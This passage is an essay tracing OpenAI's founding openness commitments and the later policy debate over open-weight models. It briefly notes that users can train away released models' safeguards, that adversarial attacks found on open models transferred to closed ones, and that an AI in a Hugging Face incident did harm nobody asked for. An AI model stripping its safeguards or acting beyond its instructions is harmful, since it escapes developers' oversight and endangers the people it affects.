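Bostrom gave two reasons why openness might help safety more than capability. First, developers deceive themselves more easily about safety, because a dangerous flaw may not show until it matters, while a lack of capability shows in everyday use. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. Second, everyone benefits from safety, whoever funds it, so researchers without a stake in the company are relatively more likely to work on it than on improving the product. Bostrom added that the second argument may reverse for an exceptionally conscientious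 developer, because openness lets in people who care less than the developer does.

He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Dr. Good loses nothing if Dr. Amoral downloads a better method of testing, and Dr. Amoral might use it if it requires few resources. In practice, knowledge about safety is hard to separate completely from knowledge about capabilities, since a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

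A company can allow outside scrutiny without releasing its model to everyone, as in METR's investigations of the Hugging Face incident and of Anthropic's research. The weakness is that the company chooses its examiners and what they may report, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Anyone can examine an open-weight model without permission. Zou and colleagues used such models to find attacks that also worked on closed models, which alerted developers to a flaw but also showed attackers how to exploit it.

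### Competition and safety practice since 2025

There is some evidence that competition has already made AI companies less cautious. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. That month it also revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the rival. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, but the policy is public and allows the response that Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

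By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were themselves complaining about the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" could worsen the risks, and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk soon agreed.

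ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the companies could in theory have slowed down on their own at any time. It lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Amodei's proposals range from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, which he thought most feasible, to an international speed limit on AI that improves itself.

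The measures that followed mostly added scrutiny. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Competition may have helped here, since one company's safety measure put pressure on its rival to match it. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, even requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by racing harder.

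The leading AI companies keep their best models closed and are still in a close race, so such a race doesn't require openness. Money, similar methods and staff who move between companies are apparently enough to keep it close. OpenAI's founders could fairly say that secrecy would not have given Dr. Good the years without close rivals that he needed. But openness makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep, because the companies in the agreement must also worry about everyone who can build on published models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

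If somebody has to require a slowdown, the political problem returns. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would have benefited it, however sincere Amodei was.

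## How far OpenAI's openness was meant to go

A laboratory might avoid some of the dangers of a close race by publishing while AI is weak and stopping before it becomes powerful. OpenAI's founders had something like this in mind from the beginning. Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but in emails and legal papers from 2015 and early 2016, he and his colleagues kept the option of withholding some of it.

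### What the founders wrote down in 2015

In his June 2015 proposal to Musk, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman promised only an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source.

On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman suggested a stricter procedure. He, Musk and Sutskever would form the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The word "potentially" made the rule broad. Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", so on his view the rule might have covered almost any major advance. Musk replied within two hours, objecting to the company's ties to Y Combinator and to how it would pay its staff, but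 not to the release rule.

The bylaws that OpenAI adopted, which took effect on 4 January 2016, do not include the rule. They are attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, and cover matters such as meetings, committees and grants in eleven pages. The omission does not necessarily mean that the founders had changed their minds. The bylaws put the board in charge of everything the company did, so it could forbid a release without a special rule, and the employment contracts may have contained one anyway. But Altman's plan would have obliged researchers to ask first, while a board with only a general power to intervene has to notice the danger itself. The form lists three directors, who are Musk, Altman and the company's president, Christopher Clark. It does not list Sutskever, the only AI researcher on the board that Altman had planned.

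The same filing includes OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which a lawyer filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. That day, Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts about spreading AI "as broadly as possible". Under the certificate, the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which is a much weaker commitment. OpenAI only had to try, and it could argue that a dangerous release would not benefit the public. The certificate also does not define when open-sourcing is "applicable".

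Lawyers often draft such clauses loosely to avoid restricting a client, so the wording is weak evidence of what the founders wanted, though it does show what they were legally bound to do. The certificate is much stricter about money. It dedicates the company's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and bars any private person from profiting from its income or assets.

### The exchange of 2 January 2016

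On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk criticising his recent interviews about open-sourcing AI. The writer said that openness was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the risk to the world, and linked to Alexander's essay for some of the arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

Sutskever replied 48 minutes later, summarising Alexander's worry about a hard takeoff. He wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

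OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued, arguing that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. A one-word reply sent after five minutes is weak evidence of what Musk understood, since he may not have thought through everything he was agreeing to. But he didn't object then, and in March he approved a similar statement by Brockman. He very probably accepted that OpenAI would hold some things back. It is much less clear whether he accepted that it might one day publish very little of its most important work.

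Sutskever's plan also has a weakness that nobody mentioned in the emails. To become less open in time, a company has to know that it is close to building AI, and a hard takeoff gives little warning. The plan works best if progress is gradual, but Alexander was less worried about openness in that case. Even if the company stops sharing its research just before it succeeds, a competitor who has its earlier papers may need only the last idea.

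Brockman's March statement was a draft reply to the *Wired* fact-checker, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The word "immediately" suggests a delay rather than permanent secrecy. His next answer relied on many agents "with about the same capabilities" to restrain a bad actor, but during a delay OpenAI's agents would be more capable than everyone else's. The two answers are compatible if the delays are short and OpenAI can be trusted in the meantime, but Brockman didn't make either point.

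The founders stated some of these reservations publicly. OpenAI's researchers took questions on Reddit later in January, and Futurism collected the answers. Sutskever explained the "Open" in the name much as he had to Musk. He said that if one of the team's discoveries made it easy to build something malicious, they would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". He also said that OpenAI's ethics committee consisted of Musk and Altman for the time being, and that the company would expand it.

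Another questioner asked what would happen if openness and safety came into conflict. Brockman answered that only the mission of benefiting humanity was fixed and that "Everything else is a tactic". He said OpenAI would put safety first if the two could not be reconciled, and would be open about any change of approach "unless doing so seems itself unsafe". Karpathy had gone further in an interview shortly after the launch, saying that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in that sense a misnomer.

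Anyone who followed the company closely could therefore have known that its openness was conditional, but people who knew only the slogan or Altman's remark to Levy would have expected more openness than the founders intended. In private, Sutskever said more bluntly that OpenAI did not need to share the science at all, and that the reason to share it now was recruitment.

### Published science, usable models and shared benefits

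"Open" can mean at least three things here. A laboratory that builds an AI able to design medicines could publish the science, so that others learn how to build such an AI. It could release the AI itself for people to run as they like. Or it could keep both to itself and share the benefits, for instance by selling the medicines cheaply or giving away the profits.

If Dr. Evil gets a similar AI and designs a poison, people who already have the AI can start looking for an antidote at once. A laboratory that has only read the papers must first find the chips and train its own model. People who have received only cheap medicines must ask the laboratory that developed the AI for help, and they are in serious trouble if that laboratory is making the poison.

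Altman's argument that many AIs would restrain a bad one depends on many people having AI they can use. Published science helps only those who can turn it into a working system in time. Sutskever's definition promises everyone the benefits of AI but doesn't guarantee them access to either the AI or the science. A company could fully meet this definition and still be the single owner the founders had warned about.

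OpenAI's public wording moved in the same direction. The launch post said AI should be distributed "as broadly and evenly" as possible. *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016), a June 2016 post signed by Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, said OpenAI wanted to distribute "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible. The change fits what Sutskever had written in January, and OpenAI used nearly the same phrase as the June post when it registered in California a year later. The founders may still have thought of the change as a small improvement in style.

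Letting people use a model on the company's own computers falls somewhere between giving them the model and sharing its benefits with them. In its 2024 post, OpenAI cited the free version of its AI, which it said hundreds of millions of people used every day, as a way it carries out its mission. Its examples included farm advice in Kenya and India and Albania's preparations to join the European Union. These users get more than a share of the profits, because they decide what to use the AI for, and they could use it to defend themselves against a criminal. It would be less useful against OpenAI, which can close their accounts and keep a better model for itself. In 2015 the founders feared Google as a provider of this kind.

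### A promise that can be withdrawn

Bostrom considered whether a laboratory could start open and become closed later. If advanced AI is far off, most of what a laboratory publishes today will be common knowledge by the final stage of development, so publishing it hardly affects how close the race is at the end. The laboratory could then gain the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers if it stopped publishing at the right time.

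But this plan removes one of the main reasons for openness, which is to prevent anyone from monopolising AI, because a laboratory that can stop publishing can also keep the finished AI for itself. Bostrom concluded that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". A laboratory that commits irrevocably, however, has to keep publishing even when someone unscrupulous is ready to use the result. OpenAI's founders wanted to reassure the world about monopoly while keeping the option of secrecy, and each aim undermined the other.

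The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can illustrate how much credibility matters, although they did not use it for this purpose. In the example with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader could afford a safety level of only 0.3. Suppose the leader promises to share all the benefits, the weaker team gives this promise a probability *p* of being kept, and sharing would make defeat as good as victory. The weaker team's enmity falls from 1 to 1 − *p*, so the leader's safety level can rise to

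0.3 / (1 − *p*), up to a maximum of 1

If the weaker team thinks the promise has a 10% chance of being kept, the risk of disaster falls only from 70% to 67%. At 50%, the risk falls to 40%, and at 70% it falls to zero. So even Sutskever's narrow promise could make a race safer, but only if rivals largely believed it. It would have less effect on a rival who cared about power. Musk was afraid of living under Hassabis's rule, and a share of DeepMind's profits would not have changed that.

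When a laboratory benefits from publishing, its years of doing so are weak evidence that it would keep such a promise once sharing stopped serving its interests. Publishing helped OpenAI hire people, as Sutskever told Musk, and Google published for much the same reason. Bostrom did think that early openness could create lock-in, either because a norm of sharing takes hold or because developers make commitments they can't easily escape.

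Outsiders also can't easily tell why a laboratory has become secretive. An AI dangerous enough to justify secrecy is probably also valuable enough to make secrecy profitable, so a responsible company and a greedy one would both keep it secret and give the same explanation. The company may not know its own motives very well. Bostrom noted that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether they are or not. An outside body could make the decision more trustworthy, but under Altman's November plan the founders would have chosen even the board's outside members.

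A company that treats openness as a tactic can also use it for other ends. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board, made public by the Musk trial. Altman wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, which was then two years old. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. OpenAI released no such model until 2025. The proposed release was partly a way to have fewer competitors, even though the 2015 argument had been that having more of them was safer.

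Bostrom also mentioned the reverse order. A laboratory may do better to start closed and decide later, if becoming open is easier than becoming closed. This order is favoured by the fact that a release cannot be undone. But a secretive non-profit would have had trouble hiring researchers who wanted to publish, and OpenAI needed them to produce work worth protecting.

### Which parts to open

Bostrom pointed out that even the most open companies of the time could have gone much further, for example by putting webcams and microphones in their laboratories so that anyone could listen to their meetings. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed "really bad" and recommended deciding separately how open to be about each part of a laboratory's work. (In mathematics, a "clopen" set is both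 open and closed.)

Krakovna distinguished strategic information, such as a company's goals, forecasts and the membership of its ethics board, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. Following Bostrom, Krakovna thought sharing strategic information was probably beneficial in both the short and long term. Bostrom was more cautious about companies revealing how capable their AI is. This lets society prepare, but it also lets a government see when to take the company over, and it may make the race worse.

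For technical information, Krakovna's recommendations depended on how much work remains for the recipient:

- **Papers and data** are essential to research and less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a description. A neural network has many settings that the original team found by trial and error.
- **All the code needed to run an AGI** would be extremely unsafe to release, especially before thorough testing. Anyone with enough computing power could start the program, and it might be hard to stop it from copying itself across the internet.
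- **Some of the code** should still be public. Researchers want recognition and need to reproduce each other's results, so a total ban would be impractical, and outside scrutiny of some parts would improve safety.

Krakovna suggested publishing the objective function, the code that defines the AI's goal, while withholding the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values without being able to build the AI.

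This suits a system whose makers write down its goal, as they did for many game-playing programs in 2016. It is harder to apply to today's language models, whose behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text and on many thousands of judgements about good answers. Readers would learn very little about what a model will do from the formula for that training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, which serve a similar purpose, but readers can't tell from a description whether the model follows it.

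Publishing papers is also riskier than it looks. Sharing papers while withholding code protects fairly well against malicious amateurs, who would struggle to rebuild the system, but poorly against a large competitor with experts and plenty of chips. DeepMind, for example, was soon using an algorithm that OpenAI had published.

Krakovna conceded that it is hard to verify how much a company shares, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. *Clopen AI* therefore ends by proposing only that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines. Such guidelines would let the public supervise the few organisations with advanced AI, as Hibbard had wanted. Because they would not give the public its own AI, they would not replace the mutual restraint that Altman described.

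### From the tax application to the Charter

OpenAI still emphasised openness in official statements after the January email. When it sought tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release its software under open-source licences, according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. This accurately described what OpenAI was doing at the time, but it was a stronger description than Brockman's "tactic", and OpenAI had an obvious reason to stress public benefit to the agency deciding on its exemption. In the same papers, it said it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

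OpenAI was plainer with the public on a mission page from when it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers. It said it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". These processes resemble the board's consent rule from November 2015, but OpenAI now planned to create them later.

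The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings and found that in 2018 the company dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI may only have been shortening the statement. Still, fear of publishing something dangerous does not explain the cut very well, because Bostrom and Krakovna thought plans were among the safest things for a laboratory to share.

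In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published its Charter, in which it promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter retains the founders' concern about concentrated power but omits their idea that many similar AIs would restrain one another. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares the Charter with the new principles OpenAI issued in 2026.

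OpenAI also committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This would relieve the pressure of a race, as Bostrom and Alexander wanted, but by leaving one fewer independent developer it would also make AI development more concentrated.

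The Charter discusses publication in its last section, "Cooperative orientation". OpenAI was still publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter contains no promise to release a trained model.

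## The argument's return in the debate over open-weight models

OpenAI published the full version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019, after holding it back for about nine months for fear of misuse. It did not release the weights of another language model for almost six years. Other people revived the case for distributing AI in 2023, when governments were considering licences for the most capable models. In May of that year, Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured such licences. By then, OpenAI was one of the companies whose power the new advocates wanted to limit.

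### Andreessen and Howard against licensing

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website in June 2023. Like Altman in 2015, he thought nobody could stop AI. He argued that AI consists of "math and code", which are much easier to get than plutonium, so suppressing it would take a world government that monitored every computer. He accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and proposed countering them with existing criminal law and with AI used by the people "whose job it is to prevent bad things from happening", meaning police, armies and security staff. Altman had relied instead on most people being good.

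Andreessen dropped the founders' fear that AI would naturally end up with one owner. He argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everybody, as Musk did when he sold an expensive sports car to pay for cheaper ones. He worried instead about regulatory capture, in which large companies use government rules to keep competitors out. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports that he also wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers. Even if a company sells access to its AI to everybody, it still decides what the AI will do and for whom.

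He was also certain that AIs obey people, while the founders had only hoped they would. He called the idea of an AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that a program has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. However, the attack on Hugging Face three years later showed that an AI can do harm nobody asked for without being alive.

Andreessen added a danger that OpenAI's launch post had not mentioned. He wrote that the "single greatest risk" was that China would win global dominance in AI, and he wanted the West to win it instead. That goal is hard to reconcile with open-source AI, which Chinese companies can download too, and even harder with the distribution argument, which is against dominance by anyone.

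Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free courses in deep learning, stayed closer to the original argument. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replied to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Howard answered the Dr. Evil question almost as Altman had, writing that "most people are not Bad Guys" and that most would use powerful models to create and to protect.

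Howard also explained how restrictions would concentrate power, which the founders had not done. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a computer or a pen, so a regulator who insists on safety has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff can still retrain the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one. Anyone who wants power will then try to get a full model by stealing it, spending about $100 million to train another, or getting a job at one of the companies or agencies in charge, so the restrictions would leave AI to the rich and the unscrupulous.

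He argued that licences are unnecessary if AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous, and disastrous if it becomes the most powerful technology in history, because they would give it to a few people. He left out a case in between that worries many supporters of licensing. AI might become good enough to help a small group kill a great many people without giving its owner power over everyone else. Restricting it would then save lives without concentrating power in the way he feared.

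Howard at least gave a reason to expect defence to keep up. He argued that if an AI can exploit a weakness in a laboratory or a power grid, another AI can find the same weakness for the defenders. He conceded that repairing it might be a big job, for example if someone had to secure every benchtop DNA printer. The attacks in Britain in autumn 2026 suggest that this concession matters more than the argument, since attackers were getting in through weaknesses their victims could have fixed long before.

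He also kept the premise that progress would be gradual. "We have time," he wrote, citing an estimate that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate now looks far too low, since even Ege Erdil's relatively late median date for full automation is 2040.

### Musk, Mozilla and LeCun

Four days after Howard's essay, Musk introduced his new company, xAI. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, quotes him as saying that nobody should want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". He said AGI was coming anyway, and he could be either a spectator or a participant. His argument keeps the founders' first two premises and their idea of a counterweight, but it does not require xAI to share anything. Musk also said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". An AI with its own curiosity differs from the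 AI he wanted in 2015, which would be an extension of each person's will. xAI published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI. It did not publish Grok-2's weights until August 2025, about a year after the model's release.

That October more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They conceded that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. Their case for safety rests on Raymond's "many eyes" argument, which has the same limits when applied to AI, and they did not claim that good AIs would restrain bad ones.

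The statement was broad enough that people who disagreed about releasing models could sign it, as the signers acknowledged. They called for a range of approaches "from open source to open science". A company could support much of that range by publishing its methods and letting independent researchers test its model, without letting anyone download it.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further when speaking for himself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as saying that proprietary AI will soon "mediate everyone's digital diet", and that this is considerably more dangerous in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open models. This danger is one company influencing what billions of people read and believe, which doesn't require superintelligence or malicious intent. It is a good reason to want several independent AI systems,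 even if those systems do nothing to stop criminals.

### Buterin's programme of defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a philosophy he called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Altman had assumed that defence could match attack. Buterin wanted people to bring this about by speeding up technologies that make protection easier and discouraging those that make attack easier.

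Defence also matters to him for political reasons. He argued that Switzerland could give so much power to its regions and voters partly because mountains made it hard to invade. People who can protect themselves have less need of an authority that pursues attackers. For example, a society with clean indoor air and fast vaccines does not have to force anyone to stay at home.

Buterin applied the idea to four fields:

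- **Physical defence** includes supplies and infrastructure that keep working during a war.
- **Biological defence** includes air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs, and early detection of outbreaks. He hoped people could take a new vaccine at home within a month of an outbreak's start.
- **Cyber defence** covers cases in which people readily agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of a password.
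- **Information defence** covers cases in which they don't, such as disputed news. He favoured tools that promote the corrections on which political opponents agree.

Buterin found superintelligence harder to fit into his argument. He described what he called "polytheistic AI", in which many companies and people develop AIs so that none grows far more powerful than the rest. This is Altman's picture, and Buterin feared it was "an inherently unstable equilibrium". His evidence came from Ethereum, whose developers don't want any one program to run more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. Many ordinary markets tend towards monopoly, and an AI that improves itself might pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance. Even if the balance lasted, he thought humans might live among the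 AIs as pets.

A blockchain is a small and unusual test, but it is one of the few cases in which people tried to maintain such a balance and recorded what happened. It suggests that distribution needs continual effort, whereas Altman seemed to expect the balance to maintain itself. Buterin's long-term hope was the same as Musk's in 2016, that people would merge with AI through a direct link to the brain.

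Buterin also asked his followers on social media whether they would prefer one group to have a monopoly on advanced AI for ten years or everyone to wait ten years. Most chose to wait in all nine polls, and in seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small and far from representative, but most respondents chose an option that Altman had ruled out in May 2015 as practically impossible. Buterin returned to the subject in January 2025 in *d/acc* (2025). Jaupi reports in *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* that he proposed a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing. Someone would have to enforce such a limit, so even Buterin, an advocate of decentralisation, came to accept some central control in an emergency.

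### Zuckerberg's unequal balance

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the most influential case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, then one of the most capable downloadable models. He argued that outside scrutiny of the models would guard against unintended harm and that a balance of power would guard against deliberate harm. In a passage quoted by TIME, he wrote that if everyone has similar generations of models, "governments and institutions with more compute resources" can check bad actors who have less.

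Altman had never explained why defenders would be stronger than Dr. Evil. Zuckerberg argues that they have more computers, so they stay ahead even when everyone has the same models. But this gives up the aim of distributing AI evenly, because people are safe only as long as the strongest parties stay strongest and behave well. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied to TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to keep themselves in power. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, added that AI-powered attacks are much more dangerous to countries with few resources and young institutions. In such a country, a criminal gang might well have more compute than the government.

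Zuckerberg also gave business reasons. He disliked depending on other companies' platforms, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's. He pointed out, as Fortune (2025) recalled, that Meta did not rely on selling access to its models. Giving them away cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, and could reduce what OpenAI was able to charge.

| | What might concentrate power | Who stops a bad actor | Whether AIs obey people |
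|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Musk, 2015 | One company, above all Google | The good majority, with AIs of their own | They hoped so |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Regulation, or a Chinese victory | Police, armies and security staff | Certain |
| Howard, 2023 | Licences, and AI that improves AI | Society at large, including experts | Assumed |
| Buterin, 2023 | Surveillance, monopoly, self-improving AI | Defences that people build in advance | Doubtful |
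| Zuckerberg, 2024 | A world of closed models | Institutions with more compute | More likely if outsiders can test them |

Of the later writers, only Howard still expects the public to restrain bad actors simply by having the same AI.

### What a released model changes

The founders had promised to share papers, code and patents. By 2023 the dispute was mostly about trained weights, which a user with suitable hardware can run immediately. The premise that publication spreads capability is therefore much more plausible than it was in 2015.

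Releasing a model's weights also removes several ways of limiting the damage. Users can train away the model's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* adds that a company may weaken them by accident when it adapts a model to its own business. Standard tests often fail to detect the change. Licences don't help much either. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

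A model without safeguards is closer to what the founders asked for. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, and safeguards let the developer's judgement override the user's. Anyone who wants people to have their own AI, but also wants it to refuse to help make a poison, has to decide whose will comes first. The founders never discussed this, perhaps because in 2015 no AI could understand a request well enough to refuse it.

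Open-weight models are also only partly open. Most developers publish the weights but keep the training data, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) distinguishes between what a developer publishes, what it permits others to do, and how it organises development. An open-weight model may be open in the first two respects and still come from a company that alone decides whether to release another. Users can keep the copy they have, but they depend on the company for a better one.

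### Measuring the added danger

In September 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published the fullest opposing case, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They agreed that open source had usually been beneficial, but thought that releasing the weights of some models likely to appear soon "may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits". They recommended pursuing the benefits in other ways. For example, developers could give selected researchers access for safety tests, and let the public share in the profits and in decisions about the technology. This would spread some control over AI without releasing the models themselves. The proposal resembles Sutskever's idea of sharing the fruits, but it also gives outsiders a say.

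In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that much of the debate lacked a proper comparison. They argued that what matters is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. A study of marginal risk should go through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would use the model and how.
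2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose 1% of the groups that try to make a dangerous germ succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 1.5% succeed when they also have an open model. The marginal risk is half a percentage point, however alarming the model's answers look. The laboratory trial with 153 novices made the same kind of comparison, since everyone in it had the internet and only half also had AI. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped several of the steps. They concluded that the research was not yet sufficient to determine how much danger open models add.

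The method corrects a real mistake, because a model that repeats what is in a library is not much of a threat. But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose each new open model raises the danger by 10% over what was already available. A reviewer who compares every model only with the previous ones may approve them all, and after ten releases the danger is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times, what it was at the start. (The same comparison applies to the benefits. When five similar open models already exist, a sixth does little to prevent a monopoly.)

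President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on models with widely available weights. During the consultation, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its report in July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's essay. The NTIA also judged open-weight models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

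This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but waiting for more carries a particular risk with open-weight models, because that evidence may arrive after developers have released a dangerous model, which nobody can then withdraw. More studies might not end the dispute anyway. CSET's overview suggests that where the effects are uncertain, people tend to judge open models by the issue they already care about most, such as security, innovation or the power of large companies. The founders' argument is unusual in treating safety and the distribution of power as the same issue.

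*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a compromise in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay freely available. Only verified researchers could download models above some threshold of danger, much as only approved scientists can use medical databases. Others could experiment with these models on a protected computer without getting the weights. The report also recommends research into models that are hard to retrain or have had specific dangerous knowledge removed, but calls these techniques immature.

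The proposal is weaker if some developers don't take part. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. By that July, according to *Beyond the Binary*, an updated open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. Those tests don't measure whether a model can help people make such weapons, but the example shows that one company's caution achieves little if a competitor gives away a similar model. *Beyond the Binary* also concedes that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness. Most of the world would then have no access to them, and the founders' fear of AI controlled by a few owners matters most at that level of capability.

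### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta since 2025

DeepSeek had already changed the debate in January 2025, when it published the weights of R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. R1 roughly matched o1, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had released the previous year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, while publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. Sutskever had given Musk much the same reason for publishing in 2016.

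Within days Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's top priority. OpenAI announced an open-weight model, delayed it for further safety tests, and released two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do. It judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk and added little to the abilities of existing open models, most of which were Chinese. The same release might have looked reckless in 2023, before DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors had released comparable models.

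OpenAI explained the release partly by saying that people should be able to build on AI made in the United States and based on democratic values, but it kept its most capable models closed. Altman's promise to Levy had covered everything the group developed, so the new policy was only a partial return to it.

Meta, by contrast, was moving toward closed models. In April 2025 it released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model against its own safety framework. In July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, a closed model. Safety may have been the reason, but Meta had also fallen behind its rivals and had begun investing enormous sums to catch up, which made giving the results away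 more expensive.

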